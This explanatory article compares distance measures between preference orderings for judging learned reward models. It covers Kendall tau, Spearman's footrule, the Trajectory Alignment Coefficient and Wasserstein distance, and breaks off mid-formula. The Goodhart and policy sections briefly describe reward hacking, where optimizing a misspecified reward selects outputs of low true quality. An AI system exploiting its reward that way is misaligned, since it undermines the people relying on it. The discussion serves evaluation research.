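# Choosing a distance between preference orderings for evaluating learned values

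## What is compared when learned values are scored

A reward model is a function that gives each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. Developers fit it to data about what people want, then use it to train chatbots, robots and other AI systems toward behavior that nobody knows how to write down as a rule. Evaluators commonly judge the function by measuring how far its ranking of the options is from a ranking they trust. Statistics, voting theory and machine learning offer several such measures, which often disagree, so a reward model can look close to the trusted ranking on one measure and far from it on another. The fitted function is called the learned reward, and the reward or ordering it should match is called the target.

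### From choices to numbers

People find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to score either one, so most of the data are pairwise choices. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. Answering took three to five seconds. Contractors could also call the clips equally good, which the researchers recorded as half a vote for each, or decline to compare them, in which case the researchers discarded the pair.

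To turn the choices into numbers they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rate sports teams. It supposes that every option y has a score r(y), and that the chance of a person picking y over z depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance, and a gap of 4 gives it a 98% chance. Training adjusts r to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimizing the sum of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over all the recorded pairs. In current systems, r is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response as input, so it can also score responses that no person has judged.

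Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding 100 to every score changes nothing, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. They also show that when people's choices don't follow any set of scores, for instance because the preferences are circular, the fit gives the Bradley-Terry model whose predicted probabilities are closest to the observed ones, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. The model can therefore rank a rare pair backward with little effect on the fit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, concludes that evaluators should judge a reward model by its pairwise accuracy on fresh comparisons (the share of pairs that it ranks as the target does), its calibration and the behavior it leads to, and should not treat its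 raw score as an absolute measure of value.

### The target is seldom fully known

These comparisons assume that there is something to check against. Where a game or simulator has a built-in score, researchers can hide it during training and use it afterward to check the result. Christiano and colleagues did this for some tasks, and judged the resulting behavior by watching it when a task had no built-in score. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) say that a comparison with the true reward is rarely possible outside benchmarks, and suggest fitting a stand-in to a much larger set of human data. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call a reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the ordering given by the true objective. They also describe that objective as unobserved, so nobody can apply this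 exact definition directly.

Human labels usually serve as the target, and they are unreliable. *PADMÉ* (2026), which tests automated evaluators of AI agents, had three annotators each judge 150 pairs. All three agreed on 77 of them, or 51%, compared with the 25% expected if each had tossed a coin. More effort produces a cleaner target. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that judge computer-using agents, had three annotators label every recorded session separately and sent disagreements to experienced reviewers, which took roughly 800 human hours in total. Its labels are still the judgments of six graduate students and three reviewers. A distance of zero from such a target means agreement with that panel, and a difference between two reward models that is much smaller than the annotators' own disagreement probably means very little.

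### Outputs, trajectories, policies and values

Evaluators rank at least four kinds of thing: single outputs, trajectories, segments of trajectories, and policies. A single output, the simplest of these, might be one reply to one prompt. A trajectory is a whole sequence of situations and actions, such as a robot's path across a room. People have trouble judging long trajectories reliably, so *PAWS* (2026), a method for learning from preferences, still uses short segments. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its outputs, and a reward function ranks policies by the average reward each earns.

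Nobody can show an annotator a sample of an abstract value such as honesty or security. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, inferred a ranking of 16 values from the choices that language models made in 3,000 dilemmas. If a model reported a falsified drug trial even though exposure would deprive patients of a treatment, the choice counted as a win for truthfulness over protection. The researchers used these wins and losses to calculate a chess-style rating for each value. They also asked two of the models which values mattered more. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked, but it came first in the rankings inferred from their choices. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) reports similar shifts between questionnaires and concrete conflicts, using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic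 values, which include security. An evaluator therefore has to decide which of a model's rankings to measure before measuring how far its values lie from a target.

Two reward functions can agree on how to rank one kind of object, such as replies, and disagree on another, such as policies. Suppose the target gives three replies the values 10, 6 and 0, and a learned reward gives them 10, 4 and 0. Both rank the replies in the same order. A policy that chooses between the best and worst replies by coin toss averages 5 under either function. A policy that always gives the middle reply gets 6 under the target and 4 under the learned reward, so the target ranks it above the coin-toss policy and the learned reward ranks it below.

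### Orders, numbers and populations

The coin toss also bears on how much of the learned reward to compare. An evaluator can keep only the order of the options, or keep the numbers as well. Elle (2025) argues for order in *Reward Model Perspectives*, claiming that any two reward models with the same preference rankings will yield the same outcomes in training. This is right if training always ends with the top-scoring reply to each prompt, but it is too strong for language models in practice. In the standard method, as Wang and colleagues describe it, developers subtract a penalty when the model drifts from its starting point. Because this penalty is set against the reward, the size of each gap between scores affects the result.

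A third possibility is to compare whole populations. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a population by its profile, the share of people who hold each possible ranking. Pairwise data do not always determine the profile. For example, one population might split evenly between the rankings ABC and CBA, and another between BAC and CAB. In both, people split 50 to 50 on every pair, but half of the first population ranks A on top and nobody in the second does. Kim and colleagues also show that a Bradley-Terry model fit to pooled choices orders the options by Borda score, the average number of options that people place below each one, so the learned order may be one that no individual holds.

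Averages lose the most information when opinion is divided into camps, and *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that repeated human ratings of the same item are often clustered or polarized. One response, used in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), is to learn a distribution over reward functions instead of a single function. Another is to compare distributions directly. Elle converted the scores that seven reward models gave to survey answers into percentages and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Elle notes that such questions have no correct answers, so the distance measures whose opinions a reward model resembles, not how many errors it makes.

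### Metrics, pseudometrics and correlations

In mathematics, a metric is a distance that meets three conditions. The distance between two items is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. It is the same in both directions. It also obeys the triangle inequality, which means that the distance from x to z is never greater than the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z.

The triangle inequality can bound a learned reward's distance from the true reward when the two can't be compared directly. If a stand-in lies within 0.1 of the true reward, and a learned reward lies 0.2 from the stand-in, then the learned reward is at most 0.3 from the true reward. Gleave and colleagues recommend this approach for benchmarks, because a good stand-in has to be built only once and each later comparison then takes little effort.

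A pseudometric is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, but it allows a distance of zero between different items. This is usually desirable for reward functions. Doubling every reward produces a different function that ranks policies the same way, so a nonzero distance between the two would reflect a difference in units. EPIC, the distance that Gleave and colleagues propose, is a pseudometric for this reason.

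Correlation also ignores the unit and the zero point, but it runs the wrong way for a distance: 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no linear relation, −1 for perfect opposition. The usual conversion of a Pearson correlation ρ is

d = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

which gives 0, about 0.71 and 1 in those three cases. The square root matters. Three sets of numbers can have correlations of 0.5 between the first and second, 0.5 between the second and third, and −0.5 between the first and third. Under the plain formula 1 − ρ, the two short legs measure 0.5 each and the direct route measures 1.5, which breaks the triangle inequality. With the root, the legs are 0.5 each and the direct route is 0.87. (The formula works because it equals half the straight-line distance between the two sets once each has been centered on zero and scaled to length 1.)

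Spearman's rank correlation is the same calculation done on ranks, so it converts to a distance in the same way. Chiu and colleagues found correlations of −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet between the values the models stated and those their choices revealed. These correspond to distances of 0.75 and 0.81. With only 16 values to rank, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

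### Policies, optimization, regret and Goodhart's law

A policy assigns a probability to each action in each situation. The standard measure of a policy's worth is its expected return, the average total reward it collects, with later rewards usually discounted (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot's reward leaves out the kitchen, some policies become tied but no two swap places. If it counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone outranks cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would rank them the other way round.

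Skalse, Howe and colleagues use "optimization" to mean any search that tends to move toward policies with higher reward, whether or not it reaches the highest. Reinforcement learning is one such search, and so is best-of-n, in which the system draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. The search changes which outputs matter. A test set shows how accurate a learned reward is on similar data, but Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that optimizing the reward necessarily moves the system away from that data.

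Regret is the value, measured by the target reward, that is lost by optimizing the learned reward instead. If the best available policy is worth 10 under the target reward and the policy trained on the learned reward is worth 7, the regret is 3. Regret depends on circumstances as well as on the two rewards. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. If A is available, the agent chooses it and the regret is zero. If A is unavailable, the agent chooses C, the user's least preferred option, and the regret is positive.

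Goodhart's law says that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Here the target is the learned reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example. A system produces two ordinary outputs 49% of the time each and a strange one 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their learned rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. If pairs of different outputs are drawn at the system's own rates, the learned reward ranks about 92% of them correctly, because the strange output is rare. Optimizing the learned reward then selects the strange output every time, and quality falls from an average of 0.74 to 0.4.

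In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) varied the strength of optimization in many small simulated environments and saw the true reward rise and then drop in 19.3% of their experiments. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), as extreme errors in the learned reward become more common, strong optimization first stops helping and then does harm.

### Five replies and four learned orderings

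Suppose an assistant can give five replies to a request, with target values A = 10, B = 6, C = 5, D = 4 and E = 0. A is far better than the rest, E is worthless, and B, C and D are close together. If these values are treated as Bradley-Terry scores, people would choose A over B 98 times in 100, but B over C only 73 times. Four learned rewards order the replies as follows.

| Ordering | Best to worst | Change from the target |
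|---|---|---|
| Target | A B C D E | none |
| P | B A C D E | A and B trade places |
| Q | A B C E D | D and E trade places |
| R | B C D E A | A drops from first to last |
| S | C B A E D | A and C trade places, and so do D and E |

P and Q contain the same kind of error at opposite ends of the list. R has four of the five replies in the right relative order but puts the best one last. S has errors at both ends but leaves B in its proper place. Which of the four is nearest to the target?

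## The case for counting reversed pairs

A simple way to answer is to count the pairs of replies that each learned ordering reverses. Statisticians call this count the Kendall tau distance. Five replies form ten pairs. P reverses only A and B, and Q reverses only D and E, so each is at distance 1 from the target. R moves A from first to last, which reverses four pairs. S also reverses four: A and B, A and C, B and C, and D and E. On this measure, P and Q tie for nearest, and R and S tie for farthest.

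*A Novel Distance-Based Approach to Constrained Rank Aggregation* (Farnoud, Milenkovic and Touri, 2012) describes this distance as the smallest number of swaps between neighbors that turns one ordering into the other. This equals the number of reversed pairs because swapping two neighbors changes the order of that pair and no other. Moving A from the bottom of R back to the top takes four swaps, one for each reply it has to pass.

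The Kendall tau coefficient puts the count on the usual scale for correlations, from −1 to 1:

tau = (pairs in the same order − reversed pairs) / all pairs

If there are no ties, every pair is either in the same order or reversed, so pairwise accuracy follows directly from tau:

pairwise accuracy = (1 + tau) / 2

| Ordering | Reversed pairs | Distance | Tau | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
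| P | AB | 1 | 0.8 | 90% |
| Q | DE | 1 | 0.8 | 90% |
| R | AB, AC, AD, AE | 4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| S | AB, AC, BC, DE | 4 | 0.2 | 60% |

A reward model's pairwise accuracy on a benchmark is therefore its Kendall tau distance in other units. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to a tau coefficient of 0.5, and the 50% expected from random guessing corresponds to a tau of 0. If a test set has one preferred and one rejected reply for each prompt, each prompt gives an ordering of two items with a tau of 1 or −1, and the reported accuracy is the average of these values rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

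### Kemeny's axioms

In 1959 the mathematician John Kemeny offered a reason for counting pairs that has nothing to do with convenience. Kemeny listed conditions that a reasonable distance between orderings should meet, and proved that only one distance meets them all. Kemeny's version allowed ties, which add complications of their own. Farnoud, Touri and Milenkovic (2012), in *Novel Distance Measures for Vote Aggregation*, restate the conditions for strict orderings, which rank every option without ties, and give a new proof. They need four axioms:

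1. The distance is a metric.
2. Relabeling the options leaves it unchanged.
3. Distances add up along a line. The distance from x to z equals the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z exactly when y lies between x and z, meaning that y agrees with x or with z on every pair.
4. The smallest distance above zero is 1.

P lies between the target and S, because it agrees with S about A and B and with the target about every other pair. The third axiom therefore requires the distance from the target to S to equal the distance from the target to P plus the distance from P to S. Pair counting meets this requirement, since 4 = 1 + 3.

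The proof starts with swaps between neighbors. By the second axiom, the distance between the orderings before and after such a swap can't depend on which options trade places, only on where in the list the swap happens. We can call this distance x for the top two options, and y for the second and third. There are two ways to get from ABC to CBA by swapping neighbors while leaving the rest of the list alone. The route ABC, BAC, BCA, CBA swaps the top two, then the second and third, then the top two again, for a total of 2x + y. The route ABC, ACB, CAB, CBA has a total of x + 2y. Neither route reverses any pair twice, so every ordering along the way lies between ABC and CBA, and by the third axiom both totals equal the distance between those two. Therefore x = y. The same argument works at each place further down the list, so the distance is the same for all swaps between neighbors.

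We can turn any ordering into any other by repeatedly swapping neighbors that are in the wrong order relative to the target. Each swap corrects one reversed pair and leaves the order of every other pair unchanged, so the successive orderings again lie on a line and the distances between them add up. The total distance is therefore the number of reversed pairs times the distance for one swap, which is 1 by the fourth axiom.

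Kemeny's original list had a fifth axiom, which says that if two orderings differ only in how they arrange a block of consecutive options, the distance between them shouldn't depend on where in the list the block stands. P and Q are a small example, since each differs from the target only in a block of two. Farnoud, Touri and Milenkovic point out that this axiom is redundant, because the two-route argument already shows that a swap at the top adds as much distance as a swap at the bottom. Someone who thinks P's error is worse than Q's therefore has to reject one of the other axioms. The natural candidate is the third, additivity. The proof depends mostly on it, though it sounds like plain geometry, and the case for the Kendall tau distance as the *only* acceptable one is no stronger than the case for additivity.

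Counting reversed pairs remains a standard choice in voting theory. In *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, Lederer (2026) assumes that voters prefer collective rankings that reverse fewer pairs from their own, partly because theorists understand this distance well. Lederer notes that it has been characterized repeatedly since Kemeny, citing Can and Storcken (2018) among others.

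### Comparisons are enough

Counting reversed pairs is practical because an evaluator needs to know only which of two options is better, not by how much. The scale of the learned reward doesn't matter either. Suppose one learned reward gives B, A, C, D and E the scores 9, 8, 3, 2 and 1, and another gives them 900, 5, 4, 3 and −70. Both produce the ordering P, so both are at distance 1 from the target.

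Some researchers define a value system so that only the order of the options matters. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a traveler who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability and gives a congested city route −5.6 and a highway −5.4. The paper treats any other function that ranks the routes in the same order as equivalent to the traveler's.

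When the options are sequences, we can freely rescale only their total rewards, not the rewards of individual steps. Suppose one trajectory earns rewards of 3 and 3 in its two steps, and another earns 5 and 0. The totals are 6 and 5. Squaring each step's reward preserves the order of the individual steps but changes the totals to 18 and 25, which reverses the order of the two trajectories.

*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence that comparisons give steadier measurements than ratings when language models are the judges. The researchers used several language models to score how strongly texts support or oppose a value such as benevolence, on a scale from −10 to 10, with 10,000 texts for each of Schwartz's values. They obtained the scores in two ways. For the ratings, a model gave each text a number. For the rankings, a model put texts in order, mostly two at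 a time, and the researchers fitted scores to the results with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists.

| Measure | Ratings | Rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Mean variance between models | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Texts on which models disagreed about the sign | 48% | 29% |
| Mean change when the prompt was reworded | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on pairs | 77.4% | 84.2% |

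The sixfold drop in variance is probably not the best evidence, because each ranking-based score pools several comparisons, and pooling reduces the variance of almost any measurement. Scores closer to zero would also vary less without being more accurate. The better agreement with human labels is probably stronger evidence, although the models still disagreed on whether a text supported or opposed the value in 29% of cases. The experiment supports collecting comparisons, but it doesn't directly show which distance to calculate from them.

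### Trajectories

Engineers who train robots and game-playing agents usually care about whole sequences of behavior. *LEMUR* (2026), a method that learns rewards for several objectives at once, is therefore tested on how its rewards rank trajectories and policies as well as individual situations.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) for this purpose. An expert compares trajectories, or probability distributions over trajectories. The evaluator then adds up the candidate reward along each one and checks whether the totals fall in the expert's order. The coefficient is Kendall's tau-b, a version of tau with an adjustment for ties:

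TAC = (a − d) / √((a + d + t₁)(a + d + t₂))

Here a is the number of pairs that the reward and the expert put in the same order, d is the number of reversed pairs, t₁ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and t₂ is the number tied only in the expert's judgment. Without ties, the formula reduces to ordinary tau.

In the worked example, a self-driving car gets a reward of 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages 4, so the reward ranks this gamble above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The reward ranks five of the six pairs as the human does and reverses this one, so TAC is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

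TAC is also unaffected by potential shaping, a common way to speed up training by adding hints to a reward. Each step earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function that scores situations, s and s′ are the situations before and after the step, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Over an endless trajectory, these extras cancel except for −Φ of the starting situation, so the totals for two trajectories with the same start change by the same amount and stay in the same order. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues prove that this invariance holds when the two members of each pair have the same distribution of starting situations, and that it can fail otherwise. An evaluator who compares trajectories with different starts may therefore penalize a reward for harmless shaping.

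To test whether the coefficient helps people, the researchers gave 11 practitioners a series of choices between two reward functions for an agent that must find food and water on a small grid. The practitioners saw a ranking of 12 trajectories that was presented as a domain expert's but was generated from the task's own score. With only the reward functions to go on, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. They picked it 93% of the time when they could also see TAC, and 95% when they were also shown a plot of the two rankings. The setting was favorable, since a real expert's ranking would contain mistakes and take time to produce.

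In the follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) again use tau-b but set a harder task. They asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft. All of them could see the total reward of both trajectories in each pair that the expert had judged, and six also saw TAC. Agents trained on those six participants' final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference is statistically significant but fragile, because one more good reward in the group without TAC would have closed much of the gap. That group's mean of 20% has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is possible with five participants only if about one participant's agents landed on the pad almost every time and the other four participants' agents almost never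 did.

Both groups made dozens of adjustments, so Muslimani, Du and colleagues also tried training a reward model to maximize TAC directly. A count of pairs changes in jumps, so training has no gradient to follow. They therefore replaced the count with a smooth curve, tanh(α × difference in total reward), which approaches the plain count as α grows. The usual preference-learning loss, based on Bradley-Terry, keeps rising as the model's rewards disagree more strongly with a label. The new loss, Soft-TAC, levels off, so a single mislabeled pair can do only limited damage. They prove that, in the limit of large α, label errors don't change the best solution as long as each label is more likely to be right than wrong.

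Soft-TAC's advantage varied in practice. On Lunar Lander, agents trained with Soft-TAC rewards landed on the pad 70% of the time, against 50% with the usual loss, but the difference was not statistically significant. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, agents trained with either loss performed about the same and earned well under half of what agents trained on the true reward did. The clearest gain came in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, with preferences for faster laps, where laps averaged 270.7 seconds with Soft-TAC and 277.7 with the usual loss. The researchers traced the gap to some comparisons that the model could not fit. Under the usual loss, these canceled the effect of the comparisons it could fit, and the weight on forward progress stayed at 0.5, compared with 7.0 under Soft-TAC.

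Pair counts are noisy when there are few pairs. If a reward ranks 80% of all pairs correctly, a random sample of 15 independent pairs estimates that share with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, or 0.2 on the tau scale. With 100 pairs, the standard error falls to 4 points. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) reports that TAC was comfortably better than chance at predicting which trained agents a judge would prefer only once the researchers had about 100 preferences, which is consistent with these error estimates.

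### Policies

Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, object that pairwise preferences are too coarse to tell a good reward model from a mediocre one. Their alternative, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), ranks policies built from pairs of preferred and rejected trajectories. The method uses the preferred trajectories to estimate how valuable each action would be to an expert. It then imitates the policy behind the rejected trajectories and shifts it in stages toward the actions the expert would favor. If the estimates are exact, each policy in the series is better than the one before, which gives a ranking without further human judgment. The candidate reward is used to rank the same policies, and PPAC is the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, averaged over starting situations. PPAC compares only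 orderings, as a count of reversed pairs does, but it does not count pairs.

The researchers tested PPAC and TAC on a grid world with a locked door and on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. For each task they built five candidate rewards, ranging from the true reward to a useless one.

| Candidate reward | TAC, both tasks | PPAC, grid world | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
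| True reward with potential shaping | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | 1 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random reward | −1 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

TAC gave a perfect score to four of the five rewards, including one that would badly distract the agent. Wang, Ou and colleagues blame the use of pairs, but the choice of pairs could explain the result more simply. Every pair compared an expert's trajectory with one from a half-trained agent, so any reward that ranked the expert's trajectories higher scored 1. PPAC ranked five policies in the grid world and 20 on HalfCheetah, many of them close in quality. Kendall tau would have compared 10 or 190 pairs if applied to those same policies, and could have given intermediate scores. The experiment changed both the objects being ranked and the coefficient, so it can't show that pair counting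 caused the perfect scores.

Other results also suggest that TAC can separate rewards well if the trajectories differ in informative ways. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) used TAC to compare five learning methods on varied trajectories from training. Scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.63 on a simulated humanoid learning to stand, and from 0.02 to 0.88 on a running task. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues recommend choosing trajectories that show qualitatively different behavior, and found that 12 such trajectories gave scores highly correlated with those from 1,200.

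### Value systems

Pair counting can also measure agreement about values across a group. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) separate what a value means from how much someone cares about it. Two firefighters might agree on which rescue was more professional and still disagree on whether professionalism matters more than saving lives whatever it takes. The researchers call agreement about a value's meaning "coherence". For each value, they calculate the share of trajectory pairs that the learned model orders differently from each person, average it over everyone, and subtract the average from 1, which gives the average pairwise accuracy. They apply the same formula to people's overall preferences and call the result "representativeness".

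The learning method was tested on simulated people in two small worlds, using comparisons held back for the test. In the firefighting world, with 15 people and two values, coherence reached 0.97 for professionalism and 0.95 for saving lives, and representativeness reached 0.97. In the driving world, with 28 people and three values, coherence was 0.89 for achievement and 0.88 for safety, but only 0.75 for comfort. All the simulated people shared one true meaning for each value, so a perfect score was possible in principle. If real people disagreed about what comfort means, no single model could reach 1, and a low score could reflect either poor learning or real disagreement.

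The firefighting results also show that learned rewards can rank test trajectories well but fail on the behavior that training produces. An earlier method, which learned only from a fixed set of comparisons, matched 91.5% of people's overall preferences on the test pairs. A rival that collected new comparisons during training matched 92.2%. The researchers then trained policies on each method's rewards and measured how well these covered the best available trade-offs between the two values. Policies trained on the true rewards scored 40.5, the rival's scored 35.4, and the earlier method's scored 0.

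### Every reversal costs the same

The main objection to the Kendall tau distance is that it treats all reversed pairs alike. Farnoud, Milenkovic and Touri give the example of a list of the ten best cities to live in, with Melbourne and Vienna in the top two places and Toronto and Calgary in fourth and fifth. Swapping either pair adds 1 to the distance, even though swapping Melbourne and Vienna changes the winner and few readers would notice if Toronto and Calgary were swapped. They also think the similarity of the options should matter. Toronto and Calgary are both in Canada, so swapping them would hardly change anyone's view of where life is good.

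The five replies show how much target value this can lose. If the assistant always gives the reply that its learned reward ranks first, then with Q it gives A and loses nothing. With P it gives B and loses 4 points of target value. With R it also gives B and loses 4 points, although R is four times as far from the target as P. With S it gives C and loses 5 points. The distances for P, Q, R and S are 1, 1, 4 and 4, which poorly predict their losses of 4, 0, 4 and 5.

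Defenders of the plain count can reply that these losses depend on facts that a set of comparisons doesn't contain, such as which options will be available. If the assistant can give only D or E, Q makes it choose E and lose 4 points, as many as P makes it lose when the choice is between A and B. An evaluator who doesn't know which choices will come up might reasonably treat all pairs as equally likely. Weighting reversals equally then has a concrete meaning, because the share of reversed pairs is the chance that the learned reward picks the worse option. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) defends TAC on similar grounds, because TAC tests how a reward ranks all the trajectories and not only those at the top.

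The other missing fact is how much better one option is than another. If all ten pairs are equally likely to come up, R loses 2.5 points per choice on average and S loses 1.4, because R's mistakes all involve A, the most valuable reply. The Kendall tau distance rates them as equal. But calculating those averages requires the target values 10, 6, 5, 4 and 0, which someone with only the order ABCDE doesn't have. Weighted versions of the distance have the same problem, since someone must supply the weights. Guessed weights could make the measure worse, and they would let a developer favor the reward model that happens to do well under them.

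This reply is strongest when the evaluator knows nothing beyond the comparisons, which is seldom the case. A developer who plans to draw 16 responses and keep the top-scoring one knows that mistakes near the top of the ordering will matter more than mistakes near the bottom, and counting every reversal equally ignores this.

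## The case for measuring how far options move

R sends the best reply from first place to last, and S moves no reply by more than two places, yet both reverse four pairs. Spearman's footrule separates them by adding up how many places each option has moved:

footrule = sum over all options of |place in the learned ordering − place in the target|

| Ordering | Places moved by A, B, C, D, E | Footrule | Reversed pairs |
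|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| R | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 8 | 4 |
| S | 2, 0, 2, 1, 1 | 6 | 4 |

Sen (2011) traces the measure to a 1906 paper by the psychologist Charles Spearman and lists recent uses in fields from search engines to genomics.

R's larger distance matches the larger loss it would cause a user. If all ten pairs are equally likely, a user would lose an average of 0.4 points of target value per choice under P or Q, 1.4 under S and 2.5 under R. The footrule ranks the four orderings in the same order as these losses, but it understates the gap between R and S. If the target values were evenly spaced, the average loss would be proportional to the sum of the squared moves, the quantity used in Spearman's rank correlation. That sum is 20 for R and 10 for S, because squaring makes one long fall count for much more than several short ones.

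The footrule also breaks Kemeny's additivity axiom. P lies between the target and S, but the distance through P is 2 + 6 = 8, while the direct distance is 6. The detour is longer because it moves B up one place and then back down. Pair counting includes both of B's moves, since each one reverses a pair, but the footrule compares only where B starts and where it ends. Anyone who thinks that an option in its proper place should add nothing to the distance has a reason to give up additivity.

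The footrule also has the practical drawback of needing a complete ranking, because an option's place depends on every other option. By contrast, an evaluator can estimate the Kendall tau distance from a random sample of pairs.

### Within a factor of two

In 1977 Persi Diaconis and Ronald Graham proved that the two measures can never be far apart. Hadjicostas and Monico (2015), in *A new inequality related to the Diaconis-Graham inequalities*, state the result as

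reversed pairs + fewest swaps ≤ footrule ≤ 2 × reversed pairs

Here a swap may exchange any two options, however far apart in the list. Sorting R takes four such swaps, so the inequality is 4 + 4 ≤ 8 ≤ 8. Sorting S takes two, A with C and D with E, which gives 4 + 2 ≤ 6 ≤ 8.

The upper bound comes from sorting one order into the other by swapping neighbors. Each swap fixes one reversed pair and moves two options by one place each, so the footrule is at most twice the number of reversed pairs. It falls below that limit exactly when three options are in fully reversed order, because an option then has to move one way and back. In S, C, B and A are fully reversed, and two places of B's movement cancel out, so S scores 6 rather than 8.

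Dasdan (2018), in *A Weighted Generalization of the Graham-Diaconis Inequality for Ranked List Similarity*, gives a short argument that the footrule is never smaller than the number of reversed pairs. Suppose the target puts X ahead of Y and the learned ordering reverses them. If X has fallen at least as far as Y's old place, we assign the pair to X. If not, Y must have risen past X's new place, and we assign the pair to Y. An option that moved k places is assigned at most k pairs, because each pair corresponds to a different place that the option passed through or reached. The number of reversed pairs therefore can't exceed the total movement. A sharper version is much harder to prove. It says that the footrule is never smaller than the number of reversed pairs plus the fewest swaps needed to turn one ordering into the other. Cornwell and McNew (2024), in *Links and the Diaconis-Graham Inequality*,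 found a new proof of it by associating each ordering with a set of linked loops in three-dimensional space.

If one learned ordering has more than twice as many reversed pairs as another, the footrule must therefore also place it farther from the target. The two measures can disagree about which ordering is closer only when the counts of reversed pairs are within a factor of two. Dasdan calculated the ratio of footrule to reversed pairs for every ordering of ten items and found an average of about 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.14. However, most orderings of ten items are nearly random, unlike a decent reward model's errors. An ordering whose only errors are isolated swaps of neighbors has a ratio of exactly 2.

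When two orderings are close to equally far from the target, which measure ranks them correctly can depend on how loss is calculated. Hadjicostas and Monico mention an ordering of four items in which the top and bottom items trade places. Swapping the first and fourth replies in the same way gives DBCAE, which has five reversed pairs and a footrule of 6. R has four reversed pairs and a footrule of 8, so pair counting puts R nearer to the target and the footrule puts DBCAE nearer. The footrule matches the average loss over all pairs, which is 1.8 points for DBCAE and 2.5 for R. If the assistant always gives the top-ranked reply, pair counting matches the loss instead, because the assistant loses 6 points by giving D under DBCAE and 4 by giving B under R.

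The factor of two is more useful to theorists than to evaluators. Developers who pool many annotators' rankings into one target face the problem of finding the ordering with the fewest reversed pairs against all the rankings, which is NP-hard in general. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (2026) uses the inequality to prove that a fast method always comes within a constant factor of the best answer. The inequality doesn't help an evaluator choose between two reward models with accuracies of 88% and 90%, because a factor of two is far larger than the difference between them.

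### Transport

The footrule is a special case of the earth mover's distance, which many papers call the Wasserstein distance. This more general distance also works when the target is a spread of opinion instead of a single list. If one distribution is piles of earth and the other is holes with the same total volume, the distance between them is the least total work needed to fill every hole, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it travels. *Fast property testing and metrics for permutations* (Fox and Wei, 2018) traces the idea to the mathematician Gaspard Monge in 1781.

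When all the piles and holes lie along a line, we can calculate the distance without searching for a plan. *ChronoCulture* (2026), which tests what language models know about cultural attitudes in different periods, gives the formula for ordered answers a₁ < a₂ < … < a_K:

W₁(p, q) = Σ |F_p(a_j) − F_q(a_j)| × (a_{j+1} − a_j), for j from 1 to K − 1

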